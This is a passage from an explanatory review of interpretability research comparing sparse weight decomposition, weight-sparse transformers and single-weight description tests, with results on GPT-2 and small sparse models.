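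$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method needs little data because it fits a matrix directly and trains no encoder. On GPT-2, a version with half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix became accurate after a few thousand tokens, while the trained baselines needed about a million.

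To find a circuit for a task, the researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on the answer, keep the top ones and freeze the rest at their average activation. SWD needed fewer nonzero connections than transcoders or the local version of VPD to preserve the same behaviour, in models of up to 27 billion parameters. An ordinary singular value decomposition, which is exact, also needed more connections than SWD, so splitting the matrix alone isn't enough. However, counting connections favours SWD because it minimises them, while the other methods' units have dense read and write directions by design.

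Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 was harder. The replacements had about 68% fewer nonzero entries and gave a cross-entropy of 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero entries on 16.4 million tokens lowered it to 3.44, but the matrices were no longer a rewriting of GPT-2's own weights.

SWD assumes that a weight matrix is close to a product of two sparse matrices in the coordinates the model happens to use. It does not assume that units are used sparsely, since every unit stays in place on every input. Rotating a layer's residual activations and correcting the neighbouring weights can leave the network's function almost unchanged, but a 45-degree rotation turns a read direction of (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71), which is no longer sparse. A rank-one piece that matters on few inputs still does after the rotation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units may depend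 on the data sample, the starting point and the budget $K$, and they present the circuits as explanations of particular tasks, not as unique parts of the model.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues avoided decomposition by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do a simple task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar training loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the network did depend on it.

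Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, according to a figure Yan and colleagues cite from the same work. Turner and colleagues report that J. Drori repeated the approach in 2026 and found that the circuits can be small and readable without being faithful to the model's computation.

Sparse models make it possible to study what a single weight does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each intended to identify the tokens where the weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

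To score a program, they deleted the weight everywhere and restored it only at the tokens the program selected as important. A program passes if this recovers at least 75% of the loss increase caused by the deletion, if restoring the weight only at the other tokens recovers at most 25%, and if the program selects no more than half of the tokens. For example, if deleting the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and restoring it at the selected tokens lowers the loss to 2.001, the program accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring the weight only at the other tokens recovers 10%, the program meets both recovery thresholds.

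Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have a single short description of this kind. The strictest version of the test, which rescores each program on ten new samples of text, gives lower figures:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
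| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it holds across four different language models used to write the programs. But a description specifies when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. Most of the programs only check for particular tokens, so they could not describe a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a passage.

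The researchers point out that working with a model's own weights avoids the common doubt about whether a learned decomposition's pieces come from the network or from the decomposition's training objective. A sparse model's weights are certainly its own, but the pressure towards sparsity is now part of the network's training, and the resulting model is not the one people wanted to understand. To address this, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. Layers from the two models must then work together in any mixture. If this works well, the sparse model could help explain the dense one, though matching activations at each layer would not guarantee that both models compute the next layer's activations in the same way.

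### Sparsity imposed and sparsity found

These methods differ in what they require to be sparse, and in whether the data could have shown otherwise.

| Method | What is sparse | How it becomes sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | Active features, which switch weights on | The researcher fixes the average number |
| VPD | Subcomponents needed on each token | A penalty favours few, but the number can vary |
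| SWD | Entries of the two factors | The researcher fixes the budget |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The model's own weights | Training forces most of them to zero |
| Interference study | Useful connections between features | The researchers measure the effect of removal |

When researchers fix the level of sparsity, the accuracy lost in reaching it can be evidence of whether a network's weights are naturally sparse, but the level itself is not. By this measure, ordinary networks don't seem to have sparse weights in their own coordinates. The full replacement of GPT-2 was inaccurate until the researchers retrained it, and sparse training takes far more compute than ordinary training to reach the same ability. The interference study measured density directly and found tens of millions of useful connections in a very small model.

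None of this is strong evidence against sparse use, which doesn't require sparse weights. Parameter decomposition would predict Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results on dense models, since a mechanism spread over many weights would leave no single weight with a simple role. But we would expect the same results if dense networks had no separable mechanisms.
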